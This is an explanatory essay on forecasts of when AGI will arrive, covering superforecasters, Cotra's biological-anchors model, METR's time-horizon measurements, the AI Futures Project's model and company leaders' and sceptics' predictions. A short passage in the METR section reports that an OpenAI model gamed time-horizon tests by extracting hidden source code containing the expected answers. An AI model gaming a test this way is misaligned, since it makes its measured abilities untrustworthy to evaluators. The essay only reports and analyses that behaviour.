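The best argument for listening to superforecasters is their demonstrated skill. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that crowd forecasts also generally matched how often events happened, based on an analysis of about a million settled questions from four platforms,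 though with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

But 2047 is much more than 300 days away. Superforecasters improve by making many predictions, seeing the results and adjusting, which nobody can do with AGI before it arrives. Samotsvety warns that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that settled within 12 months. The early signs on AI are also poor. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts had.

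Scoring also motivates forecasters less when a question may take decades to resolve. A Metaculus user whose median date for AGI is 2060 may die before her forecast can be scored. Her best reason to think hard about the forecast is personal pride, and she has no strong reason to update it later.

Self-selection, a worry with the AI Impacts surveys, is also possible on Metaculus, where users choose which questions to answer. Samotsvety raises the same possibility about its own members. LEAP's panel is less exposed to this problem because its members are invited, and it gives later dates than Metaculus. Enthusiasts on Metaculus may explain the gap, but LEAP also sets a harder test for everything except physical work, and the two causes can't be separated while the groups answer different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute could easily test this by asking its panel Metaculus's question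 word for word.

AI systems may soon make many of these forecasts. They already match top human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, and they can answer at any time, with no need for prizes or other ways to keep them interested. Researchers don't yet know how quickly their accuracy declines on less ordinary questions. A question about AGI in 2050 would also give an AI forecaster no more feedback than it gives a person.

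## Forecasts built from measured trends and models

Panels and platforms ask people for a date. Other forecasters start from something they can measure, such as the computing power used to train AI or the length of task that AI can finish, and calculate the date from that. If the quantity doubles at a steady rate, the sum is short:

time to AGI = doubling time × log₂(level needed for AGI ÷ level today)

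Forecasters usually know today's level fairly well. They argue about the doubling time, and they mostly have to guess the level that AGI needs.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built the best-known early model of this kind. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she forecast "transformative AI", AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's. She assumed that a neural network using about as much computation as a human brain would probably be enough, then estimated when someone could afford to train one.

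Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, set out her reasoning in a summary under the post:

1. The brain does the equivalent of roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. Cotra guessed that a machine built with 2020 methods would need ten times as many.
2. A network that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
3. Published results on how much data larger networks need suggested about 10^13 training examples.
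4. Training would then take about 10^30 operations for every second that a typical example lasts.

Cotra was most uncertain about the length of a training example. A network that predicts the next word can be checked almost at once, but one that learns to run research projects might have to wait years for feedback. She considered lengths from one second to 32 years, a range that changes the computation needed for training by a factor of a billion. She also considered three quite different ways to estimate that computation, and gave each possibility a weight.

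| Basis for the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, examples up to about 17 minutes long | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, examples up to about 12 days long | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, examples up to about 32 years long | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome holds information | 10% |
| All the computation a brain does between birth and age 32 | 5% |
| All the computation animal brains did over the course of evolution | 10% |
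| None of these | 10% |

The last 10%, as Epoch AI explains, allows for the possibility that every one of the estimates is far too low.

Cotra then estimated when developers could afford the computation needed. She expected better algorithms to halve the amount required every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to rise from about $1 billion in 2025 to the low hundreds of billions by 2040. She treated the chance of transformative AI by a given year as roughly the chance that someone could buy enough computation by then. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and she thought reasonable choices of inputs could give medians from 2040 to 2080.

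By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to about 2040, partly because she had lowered the level of capability she was forecasting. She now thought AI that could automate most AI research would transform the world almost as quickly as AI that could do nearly all remote work, because the first would soon build the second.

Many forecasters now think even 2040 is too late an estimate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten review of the model, attributes its late forecast mainly to its estimate of growth in "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but later data from Epoch AI put the growth at 10.7-fold. She was nearly right about spending and prices, but she expected algorithms to become only 1.3 times as efficient each year, and they became about 3 times as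 efficient.

In a simplified calculation, the assumed growth rate shifts the arrival of AGI by about a decade. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. If AGI needs a trillion times as much effective compute, developers would reach it in about 22 years, or 2042, at 3.6-fold growth a year. At 10.7-fold growth, they would need less than 12 years and reach it in about 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth to slow.

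Critics in 2020 mostly attacked the comparisons with brains and evolution, which do look strange, but Astral Codex Ten reports that the estimate barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible comparison. The blogger Nostalgebraist came closer to the real problem, complaining that a seemingly elaborate model depended on one or two numbers and that Cotra had taken her figure for algorithms from a single paper on image recognition. She had said that she had done "very little research" on it. The model's structure was sound enough that when John Crox put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to it, he got AGI in 2030. But Cotra's original version gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median, so its stated uncertainty was far too small.

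### How METR measures a time horizon

Computing power is an input to AI development, and nobody knows how much of it AGI needs. METR instead measures what AI can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on the time horizon, combined three sets of software and research tasks that take people from one second to 16 hours.

METR first pays people with relevant expertise to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model on each task several times, around eight in the version that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. Finally it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

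chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take a hypothetical model with *h* = 12 hours and *β* = 1. It succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 3-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 7 minutes. A horizon of 12 hours therefore doesn't mean that anyone could leave the model alone for a day and trust the result. Nor does it mean that the model works for 12 hours, since it may finish much faster than a person.

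METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates and fits a trend. The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The forecast depends heavily on which period the trend is fitted to, as Cotra, who now works at METR, found when she tried to forecast 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), her post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, compares the trends she could have used in January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours.

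| Years used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon implied for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |
| 2024–2025 | 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra's median guess for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR later estimated at about 12 hours, and Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

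The recent readings are much less precise than the early ones. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's first estimate of 14.5 hours fell to 12 when it fixed an error in its modelling. The suite has too few tasks that such a model can't do. Only 19 were thought to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts. METR had timed people on only five of those 19 and estimated the times for the rest. These problems affect the 50% horizon most. The 80% horizon falls among shorter tasks, which METR has more of, so the 3 hours and 6 minutes it published for the Mythos preview in May 2026 is a better starting point for an extrapolation.

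Some newer models also cheat on the tests. In June, METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, so the result is weak evidence about the trend.

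METR has since built harder tests. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) on skills relevant to speeding up AI research and warned that these skills were getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

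### From three hours to a working month

Many forecasters treat AI that can reliably do a month of software work as an important milestone. A month is about 167 hours of work, assuming a 2,000-hour working year. To reach that from 3.1 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 54, which takes about 5.75 doublings. Counting from May 2026, that would take 23 months (until April 2028) if the horizon doubles every four months, or 40 months (until September 2029) if it doubles every seven.

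The starting point hardly affects the date. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is sceptical of the whole exercise, reads the Mythos preview's 80% horizon as four hours, and starting there would bring the date at the faster rate forward by only six weeks. The end point matters more. Kokotajlo's range for the horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% success, ran from one month to a hundred years. A hundred working years is about 16 doublings from 3.1 hours, which would take until about September 2031 at the faster rate and until 2035 at the slower one. If the trend continues, even such a wide disagreement about the required horizon moves the date by only a few years.

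That last condition is the least certain. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) made the same calculation with a doubling time of 170 days and projected that AI would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability in four years, in 2029. It extended the trend that far without much confidence. Growth in computing power might slow towards the end of the period, but the horizon might also start to grow faster than exponentially.

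The September 2026 paper by more than twenty researchers gives a similar date. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, it cites some tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. This is slightly earlier than the four-month trend implies at 80% success, since three months of work would need another 1.6 doublings after the first month, pushing the date to about October 2028. Accepting a lower success rate would make the date earlier.

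These dates are for software tasks that someone has specified and that a program can usually check, not for AGI. Even by LEAP's definition of AGI, which leaves out physical work, an AI that could do month-long software tasks might still fall short of a 90th-percentile lawyer or teacher. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other tasks, such as self-driving and operating a computer, because AI's abilities vary so much between types of work. Using these dates to forecast AGI requires the further claim that an AI able to do month-long software tasks could take over much of AI research and so develop the missing abilities quickly.

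The meaning of a very long horizon is also unclear. Cotra points out that ten people can't usefully share the debugging of one fault, but any competent manager can divide up a year-long software project. If a year's work is a collection of two-week tasks, AI that can do two-week tasks might be able to do the whole project, with some copies managing others. Her colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed measuring how long a large team would take, since that may better reflect how hard a task is. On that view, the horizon measured by one person's time should soon begin to rise faster than the old trend. Cotra doubts that dividing projects this way will work completely, because splitting a six-month project into pieces that need no shared understanding might itself take two months.

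### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project tries to model the step from automated coding to AGI. Its model simulates the growth of effective compute, which depends on computing power, human researchers and the help that AI gives them. As AI does more of the coding and gets better at choosing experiments, algorithms improve faster, which in turn speeds up the improvement of AI. The simulation's first major milestone is the automated coder, and the expert-level AI that the project treats as AGI comes later.

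The original version used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. In spring 2026, AI Futures Project switched to METR's new task suite and added newly tested models. It reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount.

The August 2026 update moved the forecast slightly earlier and added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. The one that the AI Futures Project trusts most uses "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the method tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes that this excess doubles at regular intervals.

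Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift's excess over 1. That excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the count starts in August 2026, the automated coder arrives in May 2028. The table shows how the date changes with other inputs.

| Uplift today | Doubling time of the excess | Months until an uplift of 20 |
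|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 |

The first two values are the ends of the range METR found in a study of programmers. METR thought this range was too low because people who relied on AI were less willing to take part. The value of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates had risen from 1.25 seven months earlier. Kokotajlo thinks employees probably overestimate the benefit. The group's favourite method therefore has a clearer end point than METR's time horizon but a less certain current level, for which estimates differ by more than a factor of three.

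The other new method uses revenue. The group found that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The group extends this relationship to the revenue it thinks a company with an automated coder would earn. It expects growth to slow, since revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

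All three methods gave similar dates, which struck Kokotajlo and made him slightly more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, which also share a model of how effective compute grows. The group admits that it might have unconsciously picked values that fitted its existing views. It tried not to look at the results before choosing inputs, although Lifland looked at those of the simple uplift calculation before he set his.

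The forecasters also adjust the model's output by hand. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because events had run at about three-quarters of the speed in the group's AI 2027 scenario. Lifland moved his later to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was overconfident. It gave about a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He cut these to 60% and 80%, which leaves a 20% chance that there will be no automated coder by January 2035.

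In August the group also specified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, government action to slow it down. Before then, readers had no way to know this, and the forecasters had been making different assumptions. A serious slowdown would make the group's dates too early.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR needs tasks that a computer can mark, and so do AI companies when they train a model on its own attempts. Both therefore favour tasks with a clear right answer. If AI improves fastest on the tasks that are easiest to mark, a trend measured on those tasks will overstate its progress on other work.

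METR's November tests give some evidence of this. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the models fell short at some of the work that the early forecasts depend on AI taking over.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with internal data that OpenAI and Google have published on how often their models succeed at real tasks of different lengths. Naam estimates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He calculates that estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times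 too high for Google.

Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers who are new to the problem, while a company's own experts might finish the same job up to ten times faster. A ten-hour benchmark task could therefore take one hour for the people who would normally do it. That still leaves a factor of three or four for Naam to explain, and messiness is a good candidate.

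The different measurements are far apart.

| Work measured | Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| Real tasks at Google, 2026 | 80% | 9 minutes |
| Real tasks at OpenAI, autumn 2026, adjusted by Naam | 80% | 16 minutes |
| METR's suite, Mythos preview, May 2026 | 80% | 3.1 hours |
| METR's kind of task, Cotra's guess for the end of 2026 | 50% | Over 100 hours |
| Easily checked software tasks, Greenblatt's guess for the end of 2026 | 50% | Years to decades |

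The last row comes from Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. It covers fairly difficult programming tasks that need few new ideas and that AI can easily check as it works. It would be odd to call any one of these rows the time horizon of AI. Greenblatt gives only a little under a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, though that is almost double his earlier estimate.

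A shorter real-world horizon delays the date but doesn't by itself refute the argument. Going from 16 minutes to a working month takes about 9.3 doublings. Counting from October 2026, that growth would take until November 2029 if each doubling took four months, and until early 2032 if each took seven. Naam accepts that exponential growth can quickly close a gap of this size. His stronger claim is that the real-world figure is growing much more slowly than the benchmark. His evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far less between June and October than the forecasts implied.

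Four months is a short period, though, and OpenAI changed its method between its two reports. Researchers may also give a better model harder or vaguer jobs, so its success rate could stay flat while it becomes far more useful. Naam's figures are good evidence that METR's horizon doesn't describe ordinary office work, but they are weaker evidence about the rate of progress. A year of data on a fixed set of real tasks would be much more convincing.

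### What happens if the inputs slow down

The faster trend since 2024 may not last. Astral Codex Ten links the change to "test-time compute", which lets a model use more computing power on each answer. If this gave a one-off boost, the doubling time could rise back towards seven months, and models would then complete tasks as long as a working month in 2029 rather than 2028.

A more serious risk is that companies can't keep buying more computing power at the same rate. Epoch's figure of 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute combines a 3.6-fold rise in computing power with a 3-fold gain from algorithms. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at their old rate, effective compute would grow 3-fold a year. That is a little under half the previous pace on a logarithmic scale, so a horizon that had doubled every four months would take almost nine months to double.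 The 5.75 doublings to a working month would take about four years instead of two.

Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, since researchers test ideas by training models. Growth is unlikely to stop completely in the next few years, but it can't continue at this rate for long. Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run could never pass about 1% of the biggest economy's annual output. Investors would presumably refuse to fund larger runs long before that if revenue disappointed them. The early dates therefore depend on AI reaching the milestones while spending is still rising fast. If it doesn't, the chance of AGI in each later year should fall, which is one reason forecasts with a median around 2030 often leave substantial probability for dates decades later.

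### Whether AI research speeds itself up

AI could instead shorten the doubling time by doing AI research. If the first doubling of the horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon would reach a working month after 18 months instead of 23. If the pattern could continue forever, the horizon would become infinite after three years and four months. No real quantity does that, but two forecasters who read the same graph can disagree strongly if they make different assumptions about whether the doubling time will shrink.

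METR has made the most thorough attempt to find out whether this has begun. Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, improvement was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

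METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Taken literally, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but, in METR's view, could not explain why it lasted. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which each AI helps build a better one.)

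Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Naam offers two other explanations for the faster progress. Anthropic was catching up with its rivals for part of the period, which is easier than pulling ahead of them. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR saw data that Imas and Garicano did not, but it accepts that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it has the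 same problem as the time horizon.

The companies' own estimates vary even more. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Experiments, for instance, still take time to run. Anthropic's published estimate for its Haiku 5.5 model was 1.7. This was lower than METR's estimate partly because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

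The finding still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic has set itself a threshold of AI letting it make two years of progress in one, and plans to have stronger security and closer monitoring in place by then. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it had not reached that threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra as saying, after reading METR's assessment, that it apparently had.

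Even after a twofold speed-up, the loop will keep going only if each improvement in AI produces a further improvement at least as large. That gets harder as researchers use up the easiest ideas, and experiments need scarce computing power. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the assessment and says it isn't confident. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

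The time horizons of recent models already reflect any help AI gave the people who built them. A forecaster who extrapolates the fastest recent trend and then speeds it up to account for AI's help with research may therefore count the same effect twice. For this reason, it would be a mistake to halve the time until the extrapolated dates because of METR's result.

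## Company leaders, critics and the reasons they disagree

The heads of AI companies and their best-known critics usually give dates in interviews, speeches and blog posts. They rarely attach a probability, and the event they are predicting can change from one interview to the next, so their dates are weaker forecasts than those of LEAP or the AI Futures Project. Their arguments are more useful than their dates, because the two sides disagree about what AI still can't do and how long that will take to fix, and researchers can test some of those disagreements.

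### What company leaders have predicted

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). That forecast comes due between January 2027 and January 2028. In September 2026 he argued that slowing the pace of progress might allow "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, as PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports. He didn't say when he expects models to reach those levels, but his argument suggests he doesn't think they are decades away.

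Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, is unusual in giving probabilities. In May 2026 he put the chance that an AI would build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. His forecast is about automated AI research, not AGI. Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* reports that Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, expects AI at least as good as the best human expert in almost every field by roughly the end of 2027. Lin told an interviewer that this was his own view, not the company's.

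Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that AI could reach "superintelligence" within two years, according to NDTV. By August he was telling TIME that OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI before the end of 2026, and his head of research, Mark Chen, estimated that the company was about 80% of the way there. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) points out that no scale exists for measuring that 80%. TIME's reporter had also watched a demonstration of Astra, the model OpenAI released on 3 September, so Altman was partly describing a system his company had nearly finished.

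Sam Altman's latest statements give no date for AGI. On 30 November he wrote that society would "soon" have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. In early December he predicted that progress would speed up again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

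Elon Musk's best-known forecast dates from 2024, when he said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably come "next year, within two years", meaning by 2026. NDTV's May 2026 summary gives this as a forecast for "the next two years", which moves the deadline to 2028 even though Musk had said nothing new.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has given the most dates for AGI's arrival. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) mocks the difference between two of them in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* and Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) report others.

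| When Hassabis said it | Time until AGI | Years implied | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030–2035 | Tom's Guide |
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | 2031–2036 | Marcus |
| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within 5 years | By 2031 | The Decoder |
| May 2026 | 3 to 4 years | 2029–2030 | NDTV |
| About June 2026 | "2030 plus or minus a year" | 2029–2031 | Marcus |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028–2029 | Tom's Guide |

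Between January and October, the midpoint of his forecast range shifted to a date about five years earlier. Progress with AI agents, which carry out multistep tasks on their own, explains part of this shift. Some of it may reflect imprecise answers in interviews. In April he said his view hadn't changed since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted AGI in 20 years, yet three months earlier he had given a range that began in 2031. His definition of AGI may also have changed. In January he required a system to match both the best human thinking and elite athletes' control of their bodies, while Free Press Journal's account of his October definition mentions only cognition.

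### What the sceptics have predicted

Marcus accepts Hassabis's January definition and thinks AGI won't arrive this decade. He was still skeptical on 7 September, when he disputed that Astra was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said in September 2026 that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy. It is less clear when he expects AGI to arrive. A personal list of predictions by the GitHub user jdinkla gives his forecast as "10+ years" but doesn't include the date he made it.

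Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later left, said in October 2025 that the industry was over-predicting and that useful agents would take about a decade, or until about 2035. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) quotes his explanation of what would take so long: "Actually making it work." His estimate predates every model released in 2026, so he may have changed his mind.

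None of these three says AGI is impossible. Ten years would have been a bold forecast in 2016, when the American government's experts thought general AI was at least decades away. Karpathy's 2035 is within the range Hassabis gave two months later. The dispute is now mostly about whether AGI takes two years or ten. That difference matters a great deal to a government, but the disagreement is much narrower than the public argument suggests.

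### Who has changed their mind

The forecasting company FutureSearch has tracked 15 forecasters' dates since 2023. Its *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) includes only forecasters who have published at least two fairly precise forecasts of when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, several moved theirs later, including Amodei, Kokotajlo, Lifland and the Metaculus community, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Then everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier.

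That last result is weaker than it sounds, because people who saw no reason to change their forecast aren't counted among those who updated. FutureSearch also admits that its shared definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the people it tracks. The tracker leaves out Altman, Musk, Marcus, LeCun, Karpathy and Chollet, so it can't show whether the sceptics have changed their forecasts. It is most useful as a warning against treating anyone's date as fixed. Amodei, for example, has moved his forecast later since January 2025, so a newspaper that prints a quotation from that month as his current view may be wrong by a year or more.

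### Scaling and missing ideas

Hassabis expects AGI soon but doesn't think building larger versions of today's models will be enough. In December 2025 he said half of the progress would have to come from scaling and half from new ideas, according to 鉅亨網's *Google DeepMind執行長：5到10年AGI將至*. He accepted that gains from scaling were shrinking, but said people confused slower gains with no gains and that his teams' progress had never stalled. He was not very worried about running out of human writing either, since models can produce some of their own training data.

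LeCun criticizes LLMs for learning mainly from text, which he says leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, such as how a full cup behaves when you tilt it. Hassabis largely agrees. He thinks language models lack a deep understanding of space, contact and motion, and that robots and everyday assistants will need "world models", which learn how an environment changes and how actions affect it. But Hassabis expects to add these abilities to Google's existing systems, while LeCun expects to start from a different design.

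The two sides differ more over how long the missing ideas will take than over whether scaling is enough. Three-quarters of the researchers in the AAAI survey doubted that it was, and Hassabis's views are compatible with theirs. Leaders can cite the recent idea of training models on their own attempts at problems, which spread through the industry within about a year. They also expect AI to help find the next idea. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But writing more code and testing more ideas might still not produce a good one. Anthropic itself says AI that designs its own successor "is not inevitable".

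Robotics would be a good test of both views. If a model with roughly today's design learned, mostly from text and video, to cook in a kitchen it had never seen, LeCun's argument would be much weaker. If the next two generations of models improved greatly at mathematics and code but hardly at all at physical tasks, Hassabis should move his date later, at least for AGI as he defined it in January.

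### From test scores to unsupervised work

OpenAI launched Astra with nearly perfect scores. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* lists 98% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) objects that these are all closed problems with a clear right answer. OpenAI's launch materials oddly omit GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work, which covers tasks from 44 occupations. A good score wouldn't have settled much, though, because GDPval's tasks are one-shot, and most jobs consist of many tasks that depend on one another over months.

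Karpathy's point about "actually making it work" is the strongest argument here for later dates. If a job has 100 steps and a mistake in any one of them ruins the result, even a low error rate per step can make failure likely.

| Success rate on each step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

A model that scored 99% on a test of single steps would fail nearly two times out of three at a job that required 100 correct steps in a row. To become dependable at that job, it would have to cut its error rate a hundredfold, which would raise its test score by less than one percentage point.

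Optimists reply that an agent doing real work can notice a mistake and go back. That's right for software, where a faulty program often crashes or fails a test. The argument is less convincing for contracts, where a badly drafted clause may look fine until someone sues. Whether high scores carry over to a job therefore depends partly on how quickly mistakes come to light in that job, and AI will probably take over some occupations years before others that look no harder.

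In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Yet people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security. This is a long way from unsupervised work, even in AI research, the field OpenAI knows best. If OpenAI published the same figure each year for a fixed set of week-long jobs, a fall to a few per cent by 2028 would make Karpathy's estimate of a decade look much too long. The leaders' dates would look too early if the figure stayed near half while test scores kept rising.

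### Learning on the job

Current AI models don't get better with experience the way a new employee usually does over the first six months, because training sets their internal numbers and ordinary use doesn't change them. A model can read notes from earlier work, but it reads them with the same abilities it had before. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, and Hassabis lists it among the unsolved problems, along with long-term planning, better memory and consistency. He calls current systems "jagged intelligences" that do amazing things when a question is put one way and fail at elementary things when it's put slightly differently.

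Sceptics see this as a basic flaw. Most of what makes someone good at a particular job is local knowledge, such as which customer always pays late or which part of the code nobody should touch, and no company can put all of that into a training run in advance. Defenders of early dates reasonably answer that a model might not need to learn the way people do if it can keep thousands of pages of notes and search them instantly, and if its developer releases a better version every few months. But notes work best for facts, and it's much harder to write down the judgement that an experienced nurse or negotiator has built up.

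François Chollet has made the most careful attempt to test part of this. He argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system picks up new skills, not how many it already has, and he designed the original ARC puzzles to measure that. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model in games whose rules it has to work out by playing. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% under the ARC Prize Foundation's standard conditions for comparing models. OpenAI quotes a score of 99.9%, which comes from a setup with features it designed to manage the model's memory.

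Even the lower score is a large improvement in six months, and it is strong evidence against the view that ARC-AGI-3 proves AI can't adapt. The higher score came from better handling of notes and memory, without any change to the model. That large gain supports the view that notes can replace some learning. The games are short, though, so success at them doesn't show that a model would get better at a job over six months. A direct test would be to give an agent the same bookkeeping job for that long and compare how its error rate changes with how a human trainee's does.

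### GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI is here

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the Astra press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". When reporters asked what he meant, he was less definite, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. But Tech Trenches also quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." A few days earlier, Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

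OpenAI could have used the definition in its 2018 charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work", but nothing in the launch showed that Astra meets it. Filling in a tax return and laying out a circuit board are valuable tasks, but two examples are little evidence that Astra can do most valuable work. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. That definition is easy to apply but has little to do with intelligence, since a narrow system with enough customers could meet it.

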